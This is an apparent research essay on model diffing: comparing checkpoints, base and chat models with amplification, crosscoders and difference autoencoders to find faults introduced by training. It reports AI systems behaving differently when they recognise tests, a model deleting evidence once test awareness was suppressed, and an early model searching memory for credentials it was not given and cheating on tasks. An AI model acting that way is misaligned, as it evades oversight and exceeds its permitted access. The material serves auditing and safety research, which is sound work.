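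Little changed on the pretraining documents, so the features are unlikely to have simply drifted between the checkpoints. But this result provides no information about style in conversations, because most pretraining documents are not conversations with an assistant.

Neither control looks much like a honeypot, which is a long prompt with instructions for using tools and a series of emails. The ten features that rose most on honeypots include ones for colons in JSON (a data format common in tool use), document formatting and JavaScript code. These features probably rose because of training on programming and tool use. The obvious missing control is a set of equally long prompts with the same tools and emails but no opportunity to misbehave. If the feature for fake content rose on those prompts too, the final model might treat every invented office as fake, even when there is no opportunity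 to misbehave.

A language model wrote the chat questions, but neither the feature for machine-generated text nor the one for fake content is among the ten features that rose most on them. This weakens the simple explanation that the final model reacts this way to any machine-written text.

Even perfect controls would leave another problem, because the honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training. The final model had presumably trained on more of these scenarios than the early checkpoint, so familiarity could partly explain both its suspicion and its good behaviour on this test.

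### Amplifying the difference

The second method, logit diff amplification, works on the models' outputs. It comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Both models read the text so far and give each possible next token a logit. The researchers then pick the next token using

amplified logit = logit_after + α (logit_after − logit_before)

and repeat this for every token of the answer. With α = 0 the answers come from the later model, and with α = −1 they come from the earlier one. A positive α exaggerates whatever changed between them. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

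p_amplified ∝ p_after · (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose an answer turns harmful if it starts with a certain word, and training raised that word's probability from 1% to 2%. With α = 1, amplification raises it to about 4%. The same amplification applies to every later token, so a rare kind of answer can become far more common.

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About 1 in 10,000 of its answers to an unrelated question about a troubled marriage were harmful. Setting α to only 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30.

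Another of its tests involved a naturally arising fault. The prompt asked OLMo 2 1B for something harmful in no more than 50 words, much like the prompts that exposed the fault in the 7B model. Before RL, the model refused in all 50,000 samples, and after RL it complied about once in 100. At 5% of the way through the RL run, the model still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied once in 25. Amplification therefore gave early warning of a real change. But this result comes from one prompt with α = 20, and such a large multiplier might also exaggerate changes that never become visible.

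Goodfire warns that the method overestimates how often a behaviour occurs, so amplified rates should not be used in a recovery fraction. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model's logits with those of a less safe variant to estimate how often the original model fails.

The result here also depends on the choice of reference model. If the earlier model had given the harmful word a probability of 2%, amplification would leave it at 2%. If the earlier model had given it 4%, the amplified probability would fall to about 1%, half of the later model's actual 2%. Amplification can't reveal a flaw that both models share equally, and it hides one that later training only partly removed.

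That is a good reason to use more than one reference, as Anthropic did when it compared the final model with both the early checkpoint and Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model in the series. Comparison with the early checkpoint can show only what changed during the rest of post-training, while comparison with Sonnet 4 can also show traits that Sonnet 4.5 had already acquired by that checkpoint. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is less controlled, however, because the two Sonnets differ in ability and much else. If a trait is stronger in the final model than in both references, the difference is less likely to be due to a quirk of either reference.

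On the honeypots, the final model called the situation a test more often than either reference did. Amplification made such remarks even more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. In one scenario, the AI could alter or delete files in its own interest. Sonnet 4 began work on the requested report, and Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation at length without calling it a test. The amplified model wrote almost at once that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic sees this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may represent such suspicions internally even when it is unlikely to mention them.

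### A side effect of reducing sycophancy

Amplification also made the model blunter, whichever reference the researchers used. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks the bluntness probably comes from reduced sycophancy and warns that taking the same measures too far could make a model rude.

An ordinary sycophancy test would probably miss this, because polite and rude corrections both count as not giving in. The comparison with an earlier model revealed it without a test for rudeness.

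However, the rudeness appeared in the amplified model, and amplification is designed to exaggerate. Better evidence of a side effect in Sonnet 4.5 itself appears elsewhere in the system card. In simulated conversations, Sonnet 4.5 was less emotive and less positive than other recent Claude models. Anthropic wanted to reduce some kinds of sycophancy that can involve emotional language, but it says part of the decline was accidental. Sonnet 4.5 expressed happiness in 0.37% of 250,000 conversations from early testing, about half the rate of other recent Claude models.

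The later Claude Sonnet 5 shows a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that it is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" answers, meaning ones that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Many other things changed between the versions, so this doesn't prove that reducing sycophancy caused the change in tone. A second training run that left out only the training against sycophancy would test this directly. Anthropic doesn't believe that safety and expressiveness conflict in general, so a better repair might reduce sycophancy without changing the tone. Scoring such a repair would require measuring tone as well as sycophancy.

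### Was the earlier model clean?

The early checkpoint seems a natural reference for evaluation awareness because its outputs mentioned being tested less often than the final model's. But it also behaved slightly worse than the final model, and Sonnet 4 behaved much worse.

Anthropic suppressed 14 directions in the final model's activations that seemed related to recognising tests, to find out how much of the model's good behaviour depended on this recognition. Ten were features of the sparse autoencoder, including the four in the table above. The researchers derived the other four from pairs of opposed prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". As a control, they suppressed ten random features at the same strength.

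| Model | Misbehaviour on honeypots (100 prompts) | Misbehaviour on research sabotage (50 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 11% | over 40% |
| Final Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Final Sonnet 4.5, most harmful suppression | 8–9% | a few percent |

Suppressing random features in the final model produced no misbehaviour on the honeypots, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the 8–9%. In one scenario, the model worked for a company whose techniques it had been leaking to students. It normally refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test, but it deleted the files when one awareness-related direction was suppressed. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal, although the intervention may also have made the model reason less carefully.

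The figures come from small samples, with one answer per prompt, so we can't distinguish 9 out of 100 from 11 out of 100. The 8–9% is also the worst result among 14 directions. Most of the others gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing.

If we treat Sonnet 4 as the flawed model, Sonnet 4.5 as the repaired one and 0% as the target, the recovery fraction on honeypots is 1 in the ordinary test but drops to (11 − 9) / 11 = 0.18 with the worst suppression. On research sabotage it stays at around 0.9. The effect of suppression depends on the test, and on the financial-crime test it led to no misbehaviour.

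Even the 0.18 may be too harsh, because evaluation awareness was suppressed in Sonnet 4.5 but not in Sonnet 4. Anthropic expects other Claude models to depend on evaluation awareness to some degree, so Sonnet 4 might also have misbehaved more under suppression.

The early checkpoint allows a fairer comparison because the researchers repeated the experiment on it. Suppression removed nearly all its remarks about being tested, and its misbehaviour rose more than the final model's had. On the honeypots, steering along some directions raised its misbehaviour rate above Sonnet 4's. The final model's smaller increase is good evidence that part of its improvement does not depend on recognising tests, although a model with less training may be easier to disrupt with any kind of steering.

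The early checkpoint had less of one flaw and more of another, so overall closeness to it is a bad way to score a repair, as it was for OLMo 2.

The early checkpoint may also have had some evaluation awareness. Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that later training made this recognition more prominent. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5, when asked directly, was not especially good at spotting tests compared with earlier models. If Anthropic is right, the checkpoint already had the flaw but didn't show it as readily, and this is the main difference between the two models.

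The researchers also used the early checkpoint to test whether the four features could predict its behaviour without any steering. On the honeypots, the final model voiced its suspicion so often that too few other answers remained to analyse, so they took 1,000 answers from the early checkpoint instead. Among those that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. The features seem to contribute to the model's natural behaviour, but they explain little of it.

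### Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Because outsiders have no access to a commercial model's activations, Kempf and colleagues used only the answers to their 1,000 prompts from real chats to compare the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025. Besides having a language model list the differences, they ran the answers through a separate open model and checked which of its sparse autoencoder features were active more often for one version.

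Both methods found changes that Google had not documented, nearly all of them in presentation. The researchers confirmed two by counting. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

The table below lists some of the differences that the methods found. Frequency is the share of 500 new prompts on which a judge model detected the behaviour in either answer. Accuracy is the share of those cases in which the judge detected more of it in the expected version's answer. Three language models rated how interesting each difference would be if true.

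| Difference | Frequency | Accuracy | Interest (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview uses more tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 1.0 |
| Preview uses clearer headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 1.0 |
| Stable version writes more continuous narrative | 15.6% | 84.6% | 1.33 |
| Preview uses more mathematical notation | 18.8% | 78.7% | 2.33 |

The ratings are low partly because the instructions required raters to penalise purely stylistic differences, but they are about right for someone looking for a fault.

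An ordinary revision can change so much that it hides a new fault. Per 1,000 answers, the change in tables adds about 132 answers with a table, while a new fault that appeared in 0.5% of answers would add five. The first method groups recurring differences, so five scattered cases might never form a group of their own. Many faults also appear only in response to certain prompts, whereas headings and tables can appear in answers to almost anything. When Kempf and colleagues looked into why they had missed the planted assumption that users are women, they found that only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it.

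Even a method that looks for the strongest disagreements ran into formatting. The researchers fed one version's answers to both and scored each position by

KL / (H₁ + H₂)

KL measures how much the two versions' next-token predictions differ, and H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each version is. The score is highest where both versions are confident but predict different tokens. In one case, the preview opened an equation with two dollar signs in all 20 samples, and the stable version used one dollar sign in all 20. In another, one version wrote headings and the other wrote bold text. Formatting habits get high scores because they are consistent, while a fault that appears only occasionally barely changes the probabilities at most positions.

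The methods did better on planted flaws. Kempf and colleagues also compared a Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice, and both methods found the harmful advice. Under the clearest description, however, the judge saw it on only 3.4% of new prompts, whereas it saw the copy's much shorter answers on 82.6%. The differences listed for the two planted flaws had an average accuracy above 87%. Those listed for Gemini's ordinary revision were less interesting and less accurate, averaging 63.4% with the first method and 72.3% with the second, where guessing would give about 50%.

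*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly argues that earlier comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base fail to isolate the unusual behaviour an auditor is looking for. One of its two methods keeps only the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights, and the other amplifies differences in logits. The first method works because a planted behaviour is concentrated in that direction, but a fault that arose among many other changes may not be. This method also requires the weights, which Google doesn't release for Gemini.

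The control datasets in the Sonnet 4.5 audit suggest an easier remedy for commercial models. An outsider could compare the two versions once on prompts that might bring out a suspected fault and once on ordinary prompts of the same length and format, then set aside every difference that appears in both comparisons. This would remove most differences in the use of tables and headings. However, the outsider has to suspect a fault first, and model diffing was attractive because it might find faults that nobody suspected.

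### A later audit with the base model as reference

Anthropic has kept comparing models in this way. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a section on white-box model diffing in its table of contents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview goes further back in training, comparing the final model with the base model.

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task, such as searching a computer's memory for login credentials they had not been given. To see whether post-training had caused this, Anthropic collected transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the final model continue from that point. The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions considerably more often than the base model, but was slightly less likely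 to deceive or take destructive actions.

Starting both models from the same text removes some differences in style, because the base model has a long example of how the assistant writes. But the transcripts all come from occasions when a post-trained model went wrong, so they overrepresent the faults of post-trained models. The text before the cut may also contain hints of misbehaviour, which a base model is likely to continue. Anthropic acknowledges this second problem and adds that it is hard to define how a base model would naturally behave in a long programming session.

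The audit also shows that feature differences between models can be hard to interpret. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search for credentials less often, because it stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered doing so. If this feature were more active in the final model than in the base model, that alone would not tell us whether the fault had grown or shrunk. Anthropic found that features often changed their effect on behaviour during post-training. It had more success tracing some faults by searching the training data for phrases and commands that appeared in the bad actions.

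## The base model as reference for a chat or reasoning model

Anthropic used the base model as a reference in the Mythos Preview audit. The base model comes before all post-training, so it can't have picked up a fault from the SFT examples, the preference data or the RL rewards, although it may have picked up a similar one from its pretraining text. Developers often publish only the base model and the finished assistant, so outsiders may have no other earlier checkpoint to use.

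The base model is also the most distant reference. Chat models read conversations in a template, a fixed format with special markers for the start and end of each turn. Post-training teaches a model how to respond to these markers, which are unfamiliar text to a base model. A base model also has no assistant role, which is one source of the malformed answers in the sycophancy tests. Comparing a chat model with its base model therefore mixes the fault with all the other changes that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

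### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

Crosscoders offer a way to sort through this difference, because they label each feature as shared or as specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* tests how far these labels can be trusted, using the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer and sorted the features by the lengths of their two decoder directions:

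Δ = ½ · ( 1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) )

Here d_chat and d_base are a feature's directions in the chat and base models. Δ is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has zero length. A feature counts as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. There were 3,176 chat-only features and 1,437 base-only features.

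Most of the chat-only labels were wrong because of the sparsity penalty. For a feature with value f, the penalty is proportional to f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), which can produce false chat-only features in two ways.

The first affects concepts that are strong in the chat model and weak in the base model. For these concepts, the base direction reduces the reconstruction error only a little but adds to the penalty, so training can shrink that direction to zero.

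The second affects concepts that are equally strong in both models. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of f · (1 + 1) = 2f. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature for the same concept have a combined penalty of f + f, which is also 2f, so the crosscoder may learn two features where one would be enough. The researchers found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in almost the same direction.

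To catch the false ones, they measured how well a chat-only feature explains the activations of each model m:

β_m = the β that minimises Σ ‖ β · f(x) · d_chat − h_m(x) ‖²

ν = β_base / β_chat

Here h_m(x) is the model's activation on text x. A ratio ν near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

They also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on the length of the directions. It keeps only the strongest feature activations, an average of 100 per input, and sets the rest to zero. Shrinking a useful base direction therefore no longer lowers the training loss, and using two features for one concept takes up two of those 100 activations. For each crosscoder, the table gives the number of features labelled as specific to the later model and the share of these with a ratio above 0.6, which the researchers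 treat as falsely labelled.

| Models compared | With penalty | False | BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more RL | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

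The first crosscoder would have given someone looking for a fault in Gemma's chat model about 2,100 false leads. Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with the same kind of penalty for Claude 3 Sonnet, so many of the thousands of model-specific features they reported may be false too.

The models may differ more than the low counts for BatchTopK suggest, because Δ ≥ 0.9 is a strict cutoff. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, 2,035 had ratios below 0.6, compared with 982 of the 3,176 from the other crosscoder. BatchTopK also favours shared features, because one that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model scores 1.2 in total and beats a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. A variant without this bias found more chat-only features, but most of the extra ones duplicated concepts that the base model also had.

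*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, preliminary work by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the effects of this competition. In their comparisons, model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They attribute this to the crosscoder's limited number of features, which means that a feature that helps with only one model must represent more things to be worth including. They set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared by design and gave them a much lower penalty, so that they would absorb what the models have in common. Most of the model-specific features were then interpretable. When they compared a base model with an assistant trained from it, these features concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

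Oddly, the two models had nearly equal numbers of model-specific features, often for similar content. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that these are partly the same concepts, active in slightly different contexts in each model. They leave open whether such features reflect real or only superficial differences in how the models compute.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the features in advance into three groups, one exclusive to each model and one shared by both. It compares a Qwen model with a Llama model, which have no training in common. The Qwen-only features included one for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and the Llama-only features included one for American exceptionalism. However, a fixed quota of exclusive features might produce such features even where the models don't differ, which matters more when comparing two checkpoints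 of the same model.

### What the surviving features represent

The chat-only features that pass these tests are mostly about how an assistant should respond. In Gemma, one activates when the user states something false, and others activate on jokes, requests for a summary and instructions about length. A feature for personal questions reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?".

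Several features relate to refusal, each with a different trigger. The researchers added two of them to the chat model's activations while it read the question "How do I make cheese?". With the feature for harmful requests, the model said it could not give instructions because cheesemaking is complex and needs safety precautions. With the feature for stereotypes, it warned about harmful generalisations. In both cases it then discussed cheesemaking anyway.

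The recovery fraction can be misleading for features that exist only in the chat model. Such a feature has a value of about zero in the base model, so a repair that deletes it gets a score of 1. That would be right for a feature that represents a fault. But a repair would also score 1 if it removed the model's ability to notice that the user is wrong, which a repair of sycophancy needs to keep.

Template markers account for much of the difference. About 40% of Gemma's chat-only features are active mainly on these markers. This could reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with them, so the researchers tested whether the activations at the markers affect what the model writes. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the later layers of the chat model, but used the chat model's own activations at the markers. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's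 as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 candidate features did. The activations at the markers therefore account for a good part of the chat behaviour, and leaving the markers out to make the comparison fairer would remove some of what the model learned in post-training.

Including the template markers also has a drawback. In the Llama comparisons, the researchers had to replace several markers with ordinary tokens such as line breaks, because those models represent some of the markers very differently. An independent crosscoder for the same Gemma models, trained without the template, had only 1.6% of its features labelled as chat-only, compared with 4.3% here. That crosscoder was also much smaller, so the missing template may explain only part of the gap.

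A crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the two models. When everything the Gemma crosscoders had learned about that difference was added to the base model's activations, it closed 78% of the gap in predictions over the first few tokens of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the difference that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct was at least as useful for closing the gap as the part they had learned. A fault that shows in an answer's opening words, such as a failure to refuse, is more likely to appear among the crosscoder's features than one that develops slowly over a long reply.

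### Autoencoders trained on the difference

A simpler design avoids the competition between shared and specific features. It subtracts the base model's activation from the later model's on the same text, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the result:

f = ReLU( W · (a_later − a_base) + b )

The encoder learns W and b, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the difference from the active features. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes this design alongside a crosscoder for SmolLM2 360M, a very small model. The crosscoder receives both models' activations, 1,920 numbers per token, while the difference autoencoder receives 960.

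Anything the two models represent in the same way cancels out in the subtraction, so the autoencoder does not need features for it. Early tests on the Gemma pair suggest that this method captures more of the difference in behaviour than a crosscoder does.

The subtraction also loses information. Suppose one concept has a strength of 0 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, and another has strengths of 3 and 5. Both differences are 2, so the autoencoder can't distinguish a new concept from a strengthened old one. This matters for judging a repair, because a base model with a strength of 3 already has the concept and would not be a clean reference for it. To resolve this, one can find the direction with the difference autoencoder and then measure it separately in each model.

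The features still need labels, which a newer approach tries to produce directly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a tool that turns an activation into a written description, with training that rewards descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt. The paper tests whether the tool, trained only on single activations, can also describe the difference between two models, and calls the approach promising. A fluent description of a base-to-chat difference would still need a causal test, for the same reasons a feature label does.

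### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

All these methods look for things that the base model represents more weakly than the later model, or not at all. But training could also change only when the model uses its representations. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) test this possibility for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. In their method, constructive model diffing, they try to build the later model's behaviour out of the base model and a few understandable parts, instead of listing the differences between the two models.

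A tiny sparse autoencoder with 5 to 15 features first sorts the reasoning model's sentences into types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. A language model names each type from examples.

The researchers then look for a way to produce each type of step in the base model. They run the base model on text that the reasoning model wrote and find the positions where the two models would choose different next tokens. For each type of step, they train a steering vector that makes the base model choose the reasoning model's token at those positions. A small network learns how strongly to apply the vector.

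Finally they combine the two models. The base model writes the answer, with the reasoning model running alongside. When the two disagree about the next token, the autoencoder reads off which type of step the reasoning model is taking, and the researchers add the matching vector to the base model's activations. The score is

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

This is the recovery fraction in the opposite direction, from the earlier checkpoint towards the later one. The table gives the results for three reasoning models with the same base model, Qwen2.5 32B. MATH500 is a harder mathematics test than GSM8K.

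| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K: base → hybrid (reasoning model) | Recovery | MATH500: base → hybrid (reasoning model) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 69.5 → 95.5 (97.2) | 94% | 61.1 → 81.8 (95.8) | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | SFT on another model's reasoning | 69.4 → 78.4 (97.6) | 32% | 61.0 → 66.4 (97.5) | 15% |
| QwQ | SFT, then RL | 69.7 → 77.9 (97.9) | 29% | 60.9 → 66.3 (98.3) | 14% |

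Across four RL-trained models and three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap while steering only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11% for models trained by SFT on another model's reasoning. The four such models in their results average about 8%, and the figure reaches 11% only with QwQ included, but both figures are far below the 76% for RL. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base model can already perform, whereas SFT on another model's reasoning teaches new ones.

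The average of 76% combines different results for small and large models. On the two harder tests, the hybrids for the two smaller RL models recover between 83% and 107% of the gap, although for the smallest model that gap was only about ten points. The hybrids for the two larger RL models recover between 49% and 60%, so they don't reproduce a good part of what those models learned from RL.

The hybrid also gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which decides where to steer and with which vector, and whose tokens were used to train the vectors. The control experiments show that this help is not enough by itself. With random directions of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model. When the trained vectors were used but the type of step was chosen at random, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%. This suggests that part of the gap has little to do with choosing the right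 step. The vectors may also push the base model to solve the problem instead of continuing the text in some other way.

The low recovery after SFT could mean that the base model lacks those reasoning steps or, as the researchers acknowledge, only that they did not find the right vectors for them.

### A flaw made of old parts

Venhoff and colleagues studied only mathematics, so extending their result from reasoning to flaws is an inference. But if RL can improve a model's mathematics mostly by changing when the model uses existing mechanisms, it could create a flaw in the same way. Comparing the models only for new mechanisms would then miss the flaw.

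Flattery is a plausible example of a flaw that a list of chat-only features would miss. A base model can write a gushing fan letter, so it must represent flattery somehow. Post-training might leave that representation unchanged and only make it activate when a user shares a poem. A crosscoder would then label the feature as shared, and its decoder directions for the two models could be identical.

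The crosscoder results are consistent with this. BatchTopK found no features specific to the 1.5B reasoning model after its extra RL, although the training had presumably changed how it reasons. In about 60% of the 109 near-identical pairs in Gemma, the base-only and chat-only features were active mostly on different text, as one would expect if the chat model uses an old concept in new places. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts*, an important limitation of crosscoders is that they cannot distinguish new concepts from old ones whose use has shifted.

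To find such a fault, researchers would have to compare when a feature is active rather than whether it exists. They could measure the flattery feature separately on poems from users, fan letters and ordinary web text. If the chat model differs from the base model only on the poems, the fault is in when the feature activates. A repair should then lower the feature's activity on poems and leave it unchanged on fan letters. The base model is a useful reference for the fan letters because it is best at continuing such text. It is less reliable for the poems, where its feature might be inactive only because the model doesn't recognise a request for feedback.

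The training stage that produced a fault may suggest which kind of comparison to try first. A fault that appeared during RL would be more likely to consist of parts the base model already had, while one that came from imitating another model's answers might involve something new. Constructive diffing could test this by steering the base model with a few vectors, switched on according to the flawed model's activations. If this reproduces the fault, the base model already had the parts. The random-direction control would be essential, because strong steering can make even a clean model misbehave.

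### How far the difference reaches

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the difference between base models and assistants goes well beyond the format of conversations. The first looks at how predictions form inside the model. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, decodes a provisional next-token prediction p_l at each layer l and measures its distance from the model's own final prediction p_L:

gap at layer l = KL( p_l ‖ p_L )

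KL, measured here in nats, is how much two predictions differ. In all six pairs tested, including OLMo 2 7B, the chat model's intermediate predictions approached its final prediction later in the network than the base model's did.

Chat models tend to be more confident, which might explain such a gap by itself. Zhou therefore compared only tokens on which the two models' final predictions had similar confidence, overall uncertainty (entropy) and margin between the top two choices. The chat models still had a larger gap, by 0.43 nats when the output layer decoded the predictions and by 0.76 nats with decoders trained for each layer.

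But the size of the gap depends on the text. When both models were given the same answers from the chat model, the difference before matching was 1.18 nats with the chat model's template and 0.55 nats without it, so the template accounted for about half. On text from the base model, the difference was 0.61 nats before matching and close to zero after it (0.03, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.23). The matching was less exact for that text, but the gap still clearly remains after matching only on assistant-style text. Comparing the models on only one kind of text would misrepresent how much they differ.

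Zhou also replaced part of the later layers of Gemma 3 4B's chat model with the corresponding part of the base model. On assistant-style prompts, a blind judge preferred the original chat model 94.7% of the time. Scores on knowledge and reasoning questions changed little, though these tests had only 60 and 40 questions. If this holds up, such a mixture could serve as a reference with the chat model's abilities but less of its manner. But it would keep any fault that depends on the unchanged layers.

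The second study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), tests how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers collected transcripts covering about 208,000 participants and almost 26 million responses. They gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability it assigned to what the person actually did. Post-trained models predicted people less well than their base models in every domain, with the largest drop in language and reasoning tasks.

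The average effects are small. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) is 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, and 0.2 is conventionally considered "small". But the effects are growing. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the effect of instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

More confident predictions may again explain part of the result, since people's choices are noisy, but they cannot be the only cause. If post-training only sharpened the predictions, each model's top choice would stay the same and match people's responses as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that the top choices matched less often after post-training.

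Whether this makes the base model a good reference depends on the fault. If researchers want a model to stand in for survey participants, post-training causes the fault, so the base model is close to what they need. But if the fault is a reasoning error that people also make, the base model may well make it more often than the chat model. A repair could also do better than the base model. A model called Centaur, fine-tuned on part of the same data, predicted human responses better on tasks it had not seen, with an effect of 0.28.

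### Bringing the base model closer

Much of the difference between the two models is unrelated to any particular fault, so it makes sense to reduce that part before comparing them. The easiest way is to run both models on the same finished conversations instead of asking the base model for answers. Kassem and colleagues, for example, had each of their two models answer 100,000 prompts, then ran all the answers through both. To compare behaviour, researchers can write a good and a faulty answer to each prompt and measure how much probability each model assigns to them. The two answers should match in length and style, because a base model may assign more probability to whichever reads more like ordinary web text.

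The base model has to write answers before we can measure how often it would commit the fault. A few example conversations at the start of the prompt can show it how. These examples don't change the weights, so they cannot permanently add or remove a fault, but the base model will imitate their tone as well as their format.

In a hypothetical case, the flawed model flatters the user in 40% of its answers and the repaired model in 20%. The base model flatters in 4% of its answers when its prompt contains three matter-of-fact examples, so the recovery fraction is (40 − 20) / (40 − 4) = 0.56. It flatters in 22% when the three examples are warm and encouraging, and the recovery fraction for the same repair is then (40 − 20) / (40 − 22) = 1.11. Neither set of examples is obviously neutral. Giving the examples to all three models would not solve this problem, because a chat model already has its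 own style and will probably depend on the examples much less. It would be better to use several sets of examples by different writers and report the range of scores.

The examples in the base model's prompt should also avoid the situation under test. If one shows a user sharing a poem and getting honest criticism, the base model's low rate of flattery on poems reflects that example. Even unrelated examples take up space, which is a problem for long tasks such as programming sessions.

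The other option is to fine-tune the base model lightly on neutral conversations, so that it learns the template and answers in turn. Every model can then be given the same prompts, and most malformed answers would disappear. But neutral conversations are hard to find. If another model writes them, its habits can carry over even when the conversations are unrelated to the fault, as the blackmail case with Gemini showed. Short factual answers written by people would be safer, but they would also teach the model to be terse, which would give it fewer opportunities to flatter.

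Fine-tuning can also reveal or hide an existing fault. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B in a similarly light way and suspect that this mostly brought out traits the earlier checkpoint already had. If flattery appears after fine-tuning on plain factual answers, that would suggest the base model already had the fault. In another case, harmless chat training left some of the insecure-code fault visible mainly in coding prompts. A low rate of flattery in a lightly tuned base model could therefore mean that the model is clean or that the tuning hid the fault. Testing the model in contexts unlike the tuning data would help to tell which.

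## What pretraining leaves in checkpoints that behave alike

The comparisons so far looked at a checkpoint's current behavior or representations, but two checkpoints can give the same answers in every test and still respond differently to the next stage of training. A reference model that looks clean may therefore already carry part of the flaw. The steering result from the OLMo 2 SFT checkpoint is weak evidence of this, because strong steering can make almost any model misbehave. Two controlled experiments from 2026 provide better evidence, because the researchers varied the pretraining data and kept post-training the same.

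### Six branches from one checkpoint

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained six branches from it, each on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text. Two branches got ordinary web pages from differently filtered collections. The other four got mathematical web pages, synthetic educational texts, prose about how AI models ought to behave, and safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised them.

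Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The SFT examples included refusals of harmful requests, so all six branches learned to refuse. The preference pairs favor helpful answers, and DPO made every branch refuse less. Lu and colleagues wanted to know how much of its refusal behavior each branch would lose.

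They call this loss erosion. If R_b is the share of harmful requests in benchmark b that a model refuses, the erosion of branch c is

E_b(c) = R_b(c after SFT) − R_b(c after DPO)

Protection compares a branch with the one that trained on ordinary web text:

P_b(c) = E_b(web) − E_b(c)

A positive value means refusal fell less in the branch than in the web branch. Both measures use differences between checkpoints, so a branch can't score well just because it refused more at the start.

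The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of erosion over three runs, in percentage points, for the web and safety branches. AdvBench and BeaverTails are collections of harmful requests. The third benchmark is the unsafe half of XSTest, whose safe half appeared in the OLMo 2 results.

| Benchmark | Web branch | Safety branch | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 0.2 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
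| BeaverTails | 33.0 ± 1.5 | 27.8 ± 0.6 | 5.2 ± 1.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe half | 51.9 ± 1.2 | 35.7 ± 0.6 | 16.2 ± 1.2 |
| Average | 32.2 ± 0.8 | 24.0 ± 0.1 | 8.2 ± 0.9 |

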